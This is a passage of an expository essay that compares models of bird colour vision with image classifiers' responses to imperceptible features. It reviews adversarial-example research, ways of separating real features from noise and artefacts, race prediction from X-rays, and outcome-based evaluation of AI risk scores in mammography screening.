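Researchers rarely have measurements from the eyes of the species they study. Burns and Shultz used cone measurements from the blue tit, a European songbird, for all their tanagers and cardinals. In *Assessing Sexual Dicromatism*, Bitton, Janisse and Doucet (2017) counted only eight bird species whose visual systems had been fully measured.

Pooling many cones of one type averages out some of their noise, so the rarer types are noisier. In the Pekin robin, the four types occur in the ratio 1:2:2:4, with ultraviolet cones the rarest. If the most common type has a noise of 0.05, the ultraviolet type has a noise of 0.1. The ultraviolet difference that gave a Δ*S* of 3.5 when all four types were equally noisy gives 1.9 with these noise levels.

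Bitton and colleagues tested how assumptions about the eye affect these scores in 70 species of pheasant, partridge and their relatives. Varying the proportions of the cones, or the wavelength to which the fourth cone was most sensitive, changed some scores by 50% to 100%. In one species, 13 of 15 patches differed visibly between the sexes when the researchers assumed a typical ultraviolet-sensitive eye, but only 5 did with a typical violet-sensitive eye. When they tried every combination of settings for the Tibetan snowcock, its average score ranged from 0.41 to 2.81.

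The noise level often comes from another species too. *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers* uses 0.06 for peafowl, a value measured in chickens, and 0.105 for parrots, a value measured in budgerigars. Using the budgerigar value for both cones changes the result of the worked example above from 2.8 to 1.3. *The jumping spider Saitis barbipes lacks a red photoreceptor* uses the noise level of the honeybee, the only invertebrate in which anyone had measured it.

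### How misleading the human eye was

Ornithologists disagree about how much relying on human vision distorted earlier research. In 2008 Olle Håstad and Anders Ödeen concluded that human vision was inadequate for studying bird plumage. Ödeen said in *Human vision inadequate for research on bird vision* (2008) that many studies of sexual selection might need re-evaluation.

Two years later, Ödeen and Eaton contributed to a more reassuring study. *Human Vision can Provide a Valid Proxy for Avian Perception* (Seddon, Tobias and colleagues, 2010) compared human scores with modelled bird scores for 71 species of antbird. The two sets of scores were positively correlated, although in some species the sexes look alike to people but probably look different to antbirds. The researchers repeated earlier analyses with the bird scores and reached the same conclusions.

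These findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Human scores may put species in roughly the right order, which is enough for a researcher asking whether sex differences tend to be larger in certain habitats. But a correlation across 71 species does not show whether the sexes of one particular antbird look different *to antbirds*. Similarly, when Bitton and colleagues changed the model's settings, the scores of the 70 species remained very highly correlated, but individual species moved by up to 16 places in the ranking.

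The antbird result may also not extend to all birds. Antbirds have the violet-sensitive type of eye, which is closer to human vision than the ultraviolet-sensitive type, and Seddon and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly. Their bird scores come from the model, so the study shows that human scores match the model's fairly well, but leaves open whether the model's scores match what antbirds perceive.

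### Asking the animal

To find out what an animal can distinguish, experimenters usually give it a forced-choice test, rewarding correct choices with food instead of giving instructions. A chicken might learn that an orange container holds food and a slightly redder one does not. The experimenter then makes the colours more and more alike until the chicken can no longer choose reliably. The brightness and position of the containers have to vary at random, or the chicken could find the food without using colour.

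Olsson, Lind and Kelber, in *Bird colour vision*, tested chickens and people under the same conditions on a series of orange colours and a series of green ones. Lund University's *Advanced eyes cannot detect more shades of colour* reports that chickens could detect small differences, but not significantly smaller ones than people could. This raises doubt about the claim that birds see many sex differences that people miss. Since few of those differences are in ultraviolet alone, the claim depends partly on birds having finer colour vision at wavelengths people also see. Chickens are not songbirds, and the two series covered only part of their colour range, so the result does not refute Eaton, but it makes direct tests on songbirds more important.

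The human side of the comparison also needs testing. Burns and Shultz took their human judgements from field guides. Even when a guide describes the sexes as alike, people shown a patch from each might still be able to tell which came from the male.

Behavioural tests also show that the model's unit is not equally reliable for all colours. *Colour discrimination thresholds vary throughout colour space in a reef fish* reports that trained fish could detect some differences of 1.3 units but needed 5.8 units for others, so a cut-off that suits some colours would be far too low for others. In *Colour vision and background adaptation in a passerine bird, the zebra finch*, the birds performed about as well as the model predicted against one background but not against another. For such reasons, *Genetic colour variation visible for predators and conspecifics is concealed from humans*, a study of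 moths, treats the model's values only as predictions until behavioural tests confirm them.

A successful test shows only what an animal can do for a reward. Other evidence is needed to show whether it uses the difference in ordinary life, such as the experiments on mate choice and foraging that Bennett and Théry cite. Luro and Hauber looked for indirect evidence by comparing thrush species. They reasoned that a sex difference that birds can see should help most where they have little time to find a mate or could easily choose the wrong species. The modelled differences were greater in species that migrate, have short breeding seasons or share their range with many other thrushes. Differences that birds cannot see would be unlikely to follow this pattern, although something else about these species might explain it.

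### From birds to machines

Biologists can study ultraviolet without seeing it. They record it with a spectrometer and run experiments to test whether birds respond to it. Engineers can test a classifier in the same way by adding a faint texture to one copy of a scan. This is much easier than testing a bird because they can run the actual system thousands of times. The bird studies also suggest that results should be reported at several cut-offs, since the headline figure can depend on which one is chosen.

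Noise limits what a bird can distinguish, so a bird's ability to tell two similar colours apart is informative. The same ability means less in a machine. Most classifiers give exactly the same output each time they process the same file, and almost any change to the pixels will shift their probabilities slightly, so they have no natural counterpart to the just-noticeable difference. The engineer has to decide how large a change in output matters, for example one that turns "clear" into "cancer".

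The main difference between birds and classifiers is that birds use what they see to survive and breed. A thrush that mistakes another species for its own may waste a breeding season, and a hawk that overlooks its prey goes hungry. If birds consistently act on a difference in plumage, there is some reason to expect that it helps them choose a mate or find food. A classifier is trained only to match labels, and a mark left by a particular scanner may help it do that. Finding that a classifier responds to an invisible texture therefore gives much less reason to think that the texture is related to cancer.

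Eaton also had the advantage that the sex on each specimen's label did not depend on how the bird's feathers looked to people or to birds. When the sexes of a species look alike, a collector has to examine a bird's organs to determine its sex. A radiologist's label on a mammogram, however, depends on what the radiologist can see in the image.

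## Telling a real feature from noise or an artefact

Suppose a fair test has shown that radiologists cannot perceive a faint texture that a classifier responds to. The texture may be a sign of disease, noise (a coincidence in the training scans), or an artefact produced by the scanner or the network itself.

Many researchers first explained adversarial examples like the panda as noise, or as an oddity of high-dimensional data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that the classifiers were often responding to patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs.

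### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. They scale the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two categories, the label *y* is +1 for a cat, say, and −1 for a dog. A feature is *ρ*-useful, for some *ρ* above zero, if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*

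Here E means the average over all pictures of the kind in question. The average is positive if the feature tends to be high for cats and low for dogs. A useful feature is also *γ*-robustly useful, for some *γ* above zero, if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed:

E[inf *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*

The attacker chooses the change *δ* from a permitted set Δ, and "inf" is the lowest value that any permitted change can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

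Suppose ear shape and a faint texture both have a usefulness of 0.6. If an attacker can shift the ear score by at most 0.1, ear shape keeps a usefulness of 0.5. But if tiny changes to many pixels can shift the texture score by 2, its usefulness falls to −1.4, and the texture points to the wrong animal.

Human perception enters these definitions only through Δ, because researchers usually permit changes that people would hardly notice. "Non-robust" therefore does not mean "imperceptible", although people usually find non-robust features meaningless when they see them in isolation. A feature can also be robust but imperceptible, such as a large difference in ultraviolet between two feathers.

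### Removing the non-robust features

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They began with a classifier trained by adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the small change to each picture that most raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture. This discourages the classifier from relying on features that a small change can reverse.

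They then used this classifier to rewrite the training set. To replace a picture of a frog, for example, they took a random picture, perhaps of a lorry, and altered its pixels until the classifier's last internal layer responded to it much as it had to the frog. They labelled the result "frog". Anything left over from the lorry did not help predict the label, because they had chosen the starting picture at random.

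Finally, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier on the rewritten pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs. It was right 85.4% of the time, according to the figure quoted in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original pictures. It also resisted some attacks, even though it had no adversarial training itself. When the researchers rewrote the pictures using an ordinary classifier instead, the new classifier was about as accurate (82.3%) but had almost no resistance. They concluded that vulnerability to attack comes at least partly from the training data.

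Later tests weakened this result. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 81.8% accuracy on unaltered photographs, but only 12.4% under a stronger attack that could move each colour value by 4 steps out of 255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) allowed 8 steps and got 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained classifier. They found evidence that the rewritten pictures still contained non-robust features and that the new classifier used them. The experiment therefore did not fully separate the two kinds of feature, and the drop from 95.3% to 85.4% does not reliably show how much the non-robust ones contribute.

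### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a different category as a target for each training picture and added a faint pattern that made an ordinary classifier output that target. They then relabelled the picture with the target. A person would see a dog labelled "frog" or a ship labelled "truck", and almost every label would look wrong. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

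They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule under which, for example, every dog became a "frog". The fixed rule makes a harder test, because a classifier that learned what dogs look like from this set would call every dog in the test a frog. The table gives the accuracies for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with broader categories.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
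|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, original labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new classifiers did much better, so the faint patterns must have carried information that also applies to ordinary photographs.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) suspected that the patterns also contained faint traces of visible features, such as a slight change in overall colour. Goh trained a very simple classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% on the version with random targets, so some of the 63.3% probably came from such traces. On the version with the fixed rule, it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% is the more reliable evidence.

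*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the faint patterns were not necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and had it label all 50,000 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong, without altering them. A new network trained on these pictures and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the real test. In another experiment, a network that recognised handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled an "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels recognised 91% of real digits.

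Wallace argues that the wrong labels pass on what the first network had learned from correct ones. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this is compatible with their view, since the first network could pass on only what it had learned, and the second could succeed only if that also applied to ordinary photographs. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse in a field a frog, and a second network trained on that label will learn the same association. This is a good reply, but the example also shows that a useful feature need not be part of the object it predicts, since green backgrounds predict frogs in these photographs but are not part of a frog.

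### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that carry no useful feature. An ordinary attack that pushes a dog towards "aeroplane" may tint the picture blue, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran looked for changes that would fool one network, *f*, without affecting ten others trained on the same task. The attack minimised

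*L*(*f*, *x*, target) + average of *L*(*fᵢ*, *x*, true label)

where *L* is the loss and the *fᵢ* are the ten other networks. These attacks fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary attacks of the same size fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with the fixed rule. A classifier trained on ordinary attacks scored 23.7% on real photographs, while one trained on the new attacks scored 2.5%. The second classifier had learned the visible objects under their wrong names. This also answers part of Wallace's objection. The wrong labels agreed with the first network's outputs in both cases, but the new classifier learned something useful from them only when the attacks also fooled other networks.

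Nakkiran also showed that noise alone can make a classifier fragile, even when the pictures contain no hidden feature. The network had to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, and 10% of its training labels were wrong. After one pass through the pictures, it had learned a sensible rule. When training continued until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of about a hundredth in brightness could reverse almost any answer.

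Ilyas and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist. Crawford and colleagues later estimated how common each kind is by checking whether an attack on one network also changed the outputs of four others that differed only in their random starting weights. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 3 out of 255, about 40% of the successful examples had little effect on the other networks. When the limit was 8, only 0.2% did. Attacks can exploit one network's quirks with tiny changes, but stronger attacks mostly use patterns that several networks have learned.

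They also found a simple way to recognise many of the quirks. They took adversarial examples designed to fool only one network and randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured them. The network then labelled about 86% of them correctly, whereas it kept the wrong label for about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples. An engineer who suspects that a texture is noise can start with these two tests, but passing them shows only that the pattern is stable and that similar networks have learned it.

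### Two kinds of non-robust feature

Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that the formal definition of these features covers two very different things. Goh separated pictures of frogs and trucks into simple components and found none that was both useful and non-robust by itself, but combining components could produce such features.

Goh calls one kind of real but fragile feature an ensemble. It adds up many clues that are each fragile and almost useless alone. If a picture has 100 uncorrelated clues, each with a correlation of 0.05 with the label, their total, rescaled, has a correlation of 0.5. But an attacker who shifts every clue by a tenth of its standard deviation shifts the total by a whole standard deviation, and its usefulness falls to −0.5. The total contains real information, and people may miss it because no single clue stands out.

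The other kind is a containment, which mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, ear shape with a usefulness of 0.6 can be mixed with an equal amount of meaningless speckle. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.42, all of it from the ears, but an attacker can reverse the mixture by changing the speckle. The mixture meets the definition, but it contains nothing that people had overlooked.

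Containments cannot explain the experiment with the fixed rule. If the features had been containments, the attack would have changed only the speckle, so the new classifier would have learned to associate the dog's ears with "frog" and failed on real photographs. Buckner suggests that scientists might want to keep ensembles, which resemble what people call a texture, but have little reason to keep containments, because the robust part always predicts at least as well by itself.

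### Other ways of training

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They used three methods: contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match two altered versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, in which it learns to fill in missing patches; and diffusion, in which it learns to remove added noise. They then added a simple classifier to each trained network and measured its accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary pictures.

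On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 0.791 of the normal accuracy under every training method tested, including ordinary training with labels. Non-robust features kept as little as 0.307, while guessing would give at least 0.1. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and "not real features".

Usefulness under many training methods is good evidence that a feature is real, but failing this test is much weaker evidence that it is not. A network trained to fill in missing patches may not retain a speckle that barely affects the result, even if the speckle predicts the label. An early cancer might occupy a thousandth of a scan, so a method that mostly rewards drawing the rest of the breast correctly could miss it.

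Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with relabelled pictures on five collections of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Classifiers trained only on the faint patterns scored 59% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 82% at recognising pneumonia, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers chose the targets at random, so the traces of visible features that Goh found may account for some of this accuracy.

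The researchers also trained classifiers to rely mainly on robust features. On the tissue slides, these scored 76%, compared with 89% for classifiers that could use every feature. After the researchers blurred the slides, added noise or otherwise degraded them, the robust classifiers scored 46% and the others 25%. This is a strong reason not to rely on fragile features in a hospital whose images vary in quality. It does not show that those features are unreal, because degrading an image can also remove real features, as blurring a photograph of the night sky removes real stars.

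*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a geometrical explanation of why people and networks disagree. It finds that the pictures a network assigns to a category can vary in far more independent ways than the pictures people assign to it. That would help explain why adversarial examples are so easy to make, but it leaves open whether any of the extra variation corresponds to anything in the world.

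### Between signal and noise

Buckner argues that the choice between signal and noise leaves out artefacts, which are patterns that come from the interaction between the thing studied and the method used to record or process it. Unlike noise, an artefact can be perfectly regular and predict well, but it is not a property of the thing itself, as a real feature is.

Lens flare in a photograph is a familiar example. The bright discs and streaks show roughly where the light source is and how strong it is, so a program could use them to find the sun. But they are not present in the scene itself. Their shape depends on the lens as much as on the sun, so another camera would produce different ones.

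Buckner's other main example is the Gibbs overshoot. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves, known as a Fourier series. Suppose the signal jumps between −1 and 1. The sum of waves is

(4/π) [sin *x* + (sin 3*x*)/3 + (sin 5*x*)/5 + …]

Near each jump, the sum rises above 1 before settling. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump, but its height levels off at about 1.18. The peak can help someone find the moment of the jump, but anyone who takes it as a measurement of the signal will be wrong by about 18%, because the signal never exceeds 1.

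A neural network could produce artefacts of its own. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes one possible source. A network may store more features than it has internal units. The features then have to overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features at once until their combined side effects trigger the wrong category. In small networks with 100 features and 20 units, more overlap made the networks easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced the overlap.

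If this explains the panda, GoogLeNet may have labelled it a gibbon because of how the network stores features, rather than because of anything gibbon-like in the picture. Each of the nudged features could still be real under this explanation, which could be why a new classifier learns something useful from relabelled pictures. Gorton and Lewis could measure overlap only indirectly in a full-sized image network and could not change it directly, so they do not know how much of the problem it causes there.

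Buckner notes that engineers often define artefacts as unwanted. By that definition, the same lens flare would be an artefact in a news photograph but not in a film whose director added it on purpose. It is clearer to decide whether a pattern is an artefact by asking where it comes from, which is a matter of fact, and then to ask separately whether it suits the purpose. Buckner proposes three ways to investigate, each of which can be used to check the texture in the scan.

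### Tracing the feature to its cause

Early programs that generated pictures often covered them with a faint checkerboard. Researchers traced this artefact to the step size the programs used when enlarging an image from its internal representation. When the researchers changed the method of enlargement, the checkerboard largely disappeared.

To find the source of the texture, an engineer can vary one stage at a time, such as the scanner's settings, the file compression or the network's design. If the texture appears in scans from one scanner but not in scans of the same patients from another, the first scanner is probably the cause. If the texture is in the network's internal layers but not in the image file, the network is the cause.

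This check can fail if the engineer does not think of the right cause to vary. Finding one cause also does not rule out others, since a scanner may exaggerate a texture that is really in the breast. Some features may depend on thousands of weights at once, leaving no single cause for the engineer to isolate.

### Looking with unlike methods

Sociologists rarely have a method they can fully trust, so they often ask people the same question in several ways, such as surveys and interviews, and are more confident in an answer that keeps coming up. They call this triangulation. Buckner suggests doing the same with different machine learning methods, since an artefact of one method should not appear in the others.

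The check depends on the methods failing independently. Suppose each of three methods has a 10% chance of producing a certain false pattern. If they fail independently, the chance that all three produce it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance is still 10%, however many methods are used.

Networks with different designs often fail for the same reason. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they shared a design. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a possible reason. Correlations in the training data influence how a network arranges its overlapping features, and networks with similar arrangements have similar weaknesses. Comparing five network designs trained on the same labelled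 scans therefore gives much less evidence than five independent checks would.

Models trained by very different methods can still learn the same artefact if it is in the images. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to one scanner, and that scanner leaves a faint grid, models trained by every method may learn that the grid predicts disease. To rule this out, the engineer also has to change the source of the images, for example by using scans from other hospitals or another kind of imaging. Buckner points out that nobody knows which differences between methods matter until someone has found what causes each kind of artefact. Triangulation therefore works best together with tracing.

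Checking whether methods agree can also lead an engineer to reject a real feature. For example, people cannot see the ultraviolet in feathers that a spectrometer detects. When methods give different results, the engineer needs to ask whether each one could have detected the feature.

### Changing the feature and the thing

Buckner's third proposal is to intervene. If changing a feature changes the thing studied in a predictable way, the feature is unlikely to be an artefact. Buckner gives an example of a feature that fails this test. When he cycled through one forest in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of view. The aura perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but treating it with medicine would not have changed the forest.

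The texture passes this check only if changing whatever produces it in the breast would affect the disease. Adding the texture to a scan and watching the output change is not enough, because that shows only that the classifier uses the texture.

Many real features would fail even that version of the requirement. A measles rash is a real sign of measles, but covering the rash with make-up does not cure the patient. Buckner accepts that the requirement may be too strong for some sciences, which may have to settle for showing that a pattern holds across many situations.

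A better way to check whether a feature is a sign of disease is to change the suspected cause and see whether the feature changes too. Engineers can build a model breast and scan it on several machines, with and without a lump of known size. If the texture appears on every machine when the lump is present and disappears when it is removed, the lump causes it, at least in the model. Doctors can compare patients' scans from before and after a treatment that shrinks the tumour. This comparison is weaker, because treatment also changes the surrounding tissue and the hospital may have replaced its scanner in the meantime.

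### Recorded race in X-rays

A well-known case shows how hard these checks can be to apply. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which radiologists know of no way to do. They scored each network by how often it rated a randomly chosen patient from a racial group as more likely to belong to that group than a randomly chosen patient from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including images from hospitals whose data they had not trained on.

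The signal is therefore not noise in one training set, nor is it fragile in the way most of Mouton and colleagues' features were. The networks still did well after the researchers filtered out so much detail that experts could no longer recognise the pictures as X-rays.

The cause has been harder to trace. Gichoya and colleagues tested several obvious explanations, and none came close to accounting for the result. Body-mass index alone gave a score of 0.55, and patients' diagnoses gave 0.61. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way hospitals take and process the images influenced the networks' predictions in two widely used collections, which may explain part of the result. If patients of different races tend to have their X-rays taken in different departments or on different equipment, a network can learn to predict race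 from traces of the equipment in the images.

Triangulation gives an ambiguous result here. The signal for race appears in several parts of the body and several kinds of imaging, so a quirk of one scanner is unlikely to explain all of it, but hospitals in the same country may share habits and inequalities that affect every collection of images. Researchers can't change a patient's race to see whether the X-ray changes, but they could image the same people on different equipment. If the model's score for a person changed with the equipment, the equipment would be at least partly responsible. If the score stayed the same, the cause would more likely be in the body, though it might still reflect diet, work or medical care rather than ancestry.

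The reference standard here is the race that patients wrote on a form, and race is a social category whose boundaries differ between countries. A network that matches the form has correctly predicted the patient's answer, but this does not show that race is a biological property that people had failed to see.

Researchers also disagree about what the finding means for medical practice. Gichoya and colleagues worry that a network trained to diagnose disease could use the signal without anyone noticing. If doctors had missed more illness in Black patients, for example, the network could learn from the labels to miss it too. Glocker, Jones and colleagues caution in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) that a network does not necessarily use race for diagnosis just because race can be extracted from its internal states. Lotter's results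 suggest that the issue has practical consequences whatever its full cause. Adjusting for the technical differences between images, without using any information about race, reduced diagnostic networks' known tendency to miss disease more often in some groups of patients.

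## Checking the machine against later events

A radiologist and a classifier may still disagree about a scan after engineers have run every check they can think of on the feature behind the disagreement. In breast screening, later events sometimes show which was right. Norway, for example, invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years and keeps a national cancer registry. If a classifier flags a scan that radiologists cleared, and a biopsy later finds cancer in the same place, the classifier was probably right. The later diagnosis then serves as an outcome standard, which is a reference standard based on later events.

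Someone has to decide which later events count, though, and the same flags can score anything from 0% to 100% depending on that decision.

### Forty-three early flags

In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI models on about 130,000 old screening examinations from one Norwegian hospital. Each model gives an examination a risk score and marks suspicious areas. The researchers selected 281 women whose cancer was found at a screening and who had attended two earlier screenings, four and two years before. Model A, a commercial program called Lunit INSIGHT MMG, placed 43 of these women in the top tenth of risk scores at both earlier screenings. Model B, which the Norwegian Computing Center developed with Norway's cancer registry, did so for 47.

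Two radiologists re-examined the old mammograms, knowing where each cancer had later appeared. They graded each of those locations as showing nothing, a non-specific sign that would probably not have led to further tests, a subtle but significant sign, or an obvious finding that the original readers had missed. They also recorded whether the model's mark lay within the boundary of the later cancer in at least one of the two X-ray views.

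The table scores the same flags by four standards.

| What makes a flag right | Model A, four years before | Model A, two years before | Model B, four years before | Model B, two years before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening found cancer at the time | 0 of 43 | 0 of 43 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| Mark lies on the later cancer, and reviewers see at least a significant sign there | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Mark lies on the later cancer | 26 | 35 | 27 | 35 |
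| The woman later has cancer | 43 | 43 | 47 | 47 |

The top and bottom rows can't be used to judge the models, because they follow from how the researchers chose the women. Every woman in the sample eventually had cancer, and her two earlier screenings had not found it. A program that flagged women at random would also have scored zero by the first standard and 100% by the last.

The number of flags is more informative. If model A's scores were unrelated to cancer, only about a tenth of the 281 women, or 28, would have been in its top tenth on both occasions, even if each woman's score never changed. In fact, 43 were.

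The third row is better evidence, because a mark had to lie inside the cancer to count. The cancers were typically 11 to 15 millimetres across when doctors found them, so a mark placed at random would seldom land on one. Model A could place several marks on a scan, which makes a lucky hit more likely, but luck is still a poor explanation for 26 hits out of 43. The other 17 flags are errors by this standard, although all 17 women later had cancer.

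The second row again uses human sight as the standard. This version is generous because reviewers who know where a cancer appeared are more likely to find a sign of it than someone reading the scan for the first time. Even so, they graded only 3 of model A's 26 well-placed marks as lying on a significant sign or an obvious finding. They saw non-specific signs under 10 others and nothing under the remaining 13.

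Those 13 marks are the closest the study comes to a feature that people cannot perceive. The reviewers had unlimited hindsight and still saw nothing. But their grades depended partly on how cautious they were, and both worked at the hospital whose readings they were reviewing. A forced-choice test would be more convincing. It would pair each of the 13 scans with one from a woman who stayed healthy, point to the same spot in both, and ask radiologists which woman later developed cancer there.

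### Counting the flags that came to nothing

Testing a model only on women with cancer cannot show how often it flags women without cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues acknowledge that if screening programmes treated the top tenth of scores as positive, about 93% of the flagged examinations would not represent cancer.

*Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* (Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues, 2024) included the healthy women. The researchers ran the same commercial program on three consecutive screenings of 116,495 Norwegian women. In 1,607 of them, a cancer was found at the third screening or within two years after it; in the other 114,888, none was. The table shows the results when the researchers counted only the top 1% of scores as positive.

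| Screening | Flagged, later had cancer | Flagged, no cancer | Share of flags followed by cancer | Share of cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73 | 849 | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| Second | 139 | 790 | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Third | 850 | 792 | 51.8% | 52.9% |

About 8% of the women flagged at the first screening were later diagnosed with cancer, compared with 1.4% of all the women in the study. A flagged woman was therefore nearly six times as likely as the average participant to be diagnosed in the next several years. A company selling the program could accurately cite that figure, and a critic could just as accurately cite that 92% of the flagged women had no such diagnosis, or that the program failed to flag 1,534 of the 1,607 women who were diagnosed.

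Age may explain a little of the sixfold difference, since older women are more likely to get breast cancer. It cannot explain much, because the women who later had cancer were only one to two years older on average at the first screening.

### How long to wait

Gjesvik and colleagues counted a woman as free of cancer if she had not been diagnosed by two years after her third screening (about six years after her first). Some of the 849 women whose flags they counted as false may have been diagnosed in year seven. If Martiniussen and colleagues had stopped counting after two years, all 43 flags raised four years before diagnosis would have looked false.

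Waiting longer can make a program look more accurate than it is. Suppose one woman in ten eventually gets breast cancer. If researchers wait long enough, a program that flags women at random will be "right" about 10% of the time. The share of correct flags therefore means little unless researchers compare it with the cancer rate among all women over the same period. They should also fix the period in advance so that they can't choose the one that makes the program look best.

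A long wait also weakens the link between the diagnosis and the scan. A cancer found one year after a mammogram was very probably there when the mammogram was taken. One found ten years later may not have existed then, so it is poor evidence that anything in the original image was a sign of a tumour.

### Risk and presence

A program can predict cancer without detecting any, because age and dense breast tissue both predict it. If a program outputs "cancer" for a woman because her tissue is dense, and she gets cancer six years later, a standard based on later outcomes may count the output as correct. But the program has only identified her as being at higher risk. She might benefit from more frequent screening, though a biopsy of the place the program marked would find no cancer.

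Gjesvik and colleagues' data help to separate general risk from signs specific to one breast, because a woman's breasts have the same age, genes and hormones. At the first screening, the breast that later had a screen-detected cancer scored 19.2 out of 100 on average, the same woman's other breast scored 9.5, and the average for women who stayed free of cancer was 7.1. The other breast was therefore only 2.4 points above the average for healthy women, while the breast that later had cancer was a further 9.7 points higher. Most of the difference was specific to one breast. If the program had detected only general risk, both breasts should have scored about equally high.

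The gap also widened with time. By the third screening, the average score was 82.7 for the breast with the cancer and 5.0 for the other. In *AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk*, Gotkine and Sohrabi (2026) report a similar pattern, with scores that rise in women who develop cancer and stay level in women who don't.

This is good evidence that the program often responds to something local, but it could be responding to a harmless change in the tissue that sometimes turns cancerous later. A diagnosis years afterwards can't show whether an early tumour was already there or whether one started in that place later.

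A study of cancers that were present all along avoids this problem. *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined 128 biopsy-confirmed cancers from a hospital in Seoul. A specialist could see no sign of them on the mammograms, even with access to the patients' histories and any other scans. An earlier version of the same commercial program gave 49 of these mammograms a positive score. The researchers compared its marks with ultrasound and MRI scans and with pathology reports, and found that it had marked the right place in 40 cases, or 31% of the 128.

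The other nine marks were in the wrong place. Four were on asymmetric tissue, which also misleads radiologists. Two were artefacts of a faulty brightness setting in the images. Two were on normal tissue, for no reason anyone could identify. The last was on a lymph node to which the cancer had spread. The researchers counted it as an error because they were looking for the tumour in the breast, but it would have been correct if they had been looking for cancer anywhere in the image.

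Every woman in this study had cancer too, so it cannot show how often the program marks healthy tissue. One of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the program. Because only one specialist read each mammogram, a second specialist might have seen some of the 128 cancers.

### Cancers that surface only if someone looks

An outcome standard is only as good as the search for the outcome. Suppose that 1% of women have a tiny cancer that only an MRI scan can show, and that a program flags women at random. If a hospital gives MRI scans only to the flagged women, every tiny cancer it finds will be in a woman the program flagged, so the program will seem very good at finding them.

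If nobody follows up a program's flags, a correct flag on a small cancer counts as false until someone else finds the tumour. This applies to Gjesvik and colleagues' study, since they ran the program on old scans and no doctor had acted on its scores. They note that radiologists had found the cancers in the study's records, which makes it hard to judge how the program would perform alone.

Finding interval cancers depends less on radiologists, because these cancers come to light between screenings, often when a woman notices a lump. The study included 342 of them, and scores from the first screening followed much the same pattern, averaging 17.8 for the breast that later had the cancer and 10.5 for the other. The program's scores therefore predict more than what radiologists will notice at the next screening.

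*AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) describes a recent trial in Stockholm. Researchers ran an AI model on the mammograms of 59,810 women whose results had been normal. The model rated 4,555 of them as being at high risk of hidden cancer, and 1,315 of these women joined the trial. The researchers randomly assigned them either to an offer of an MRI scan or to ordinary screening alone.

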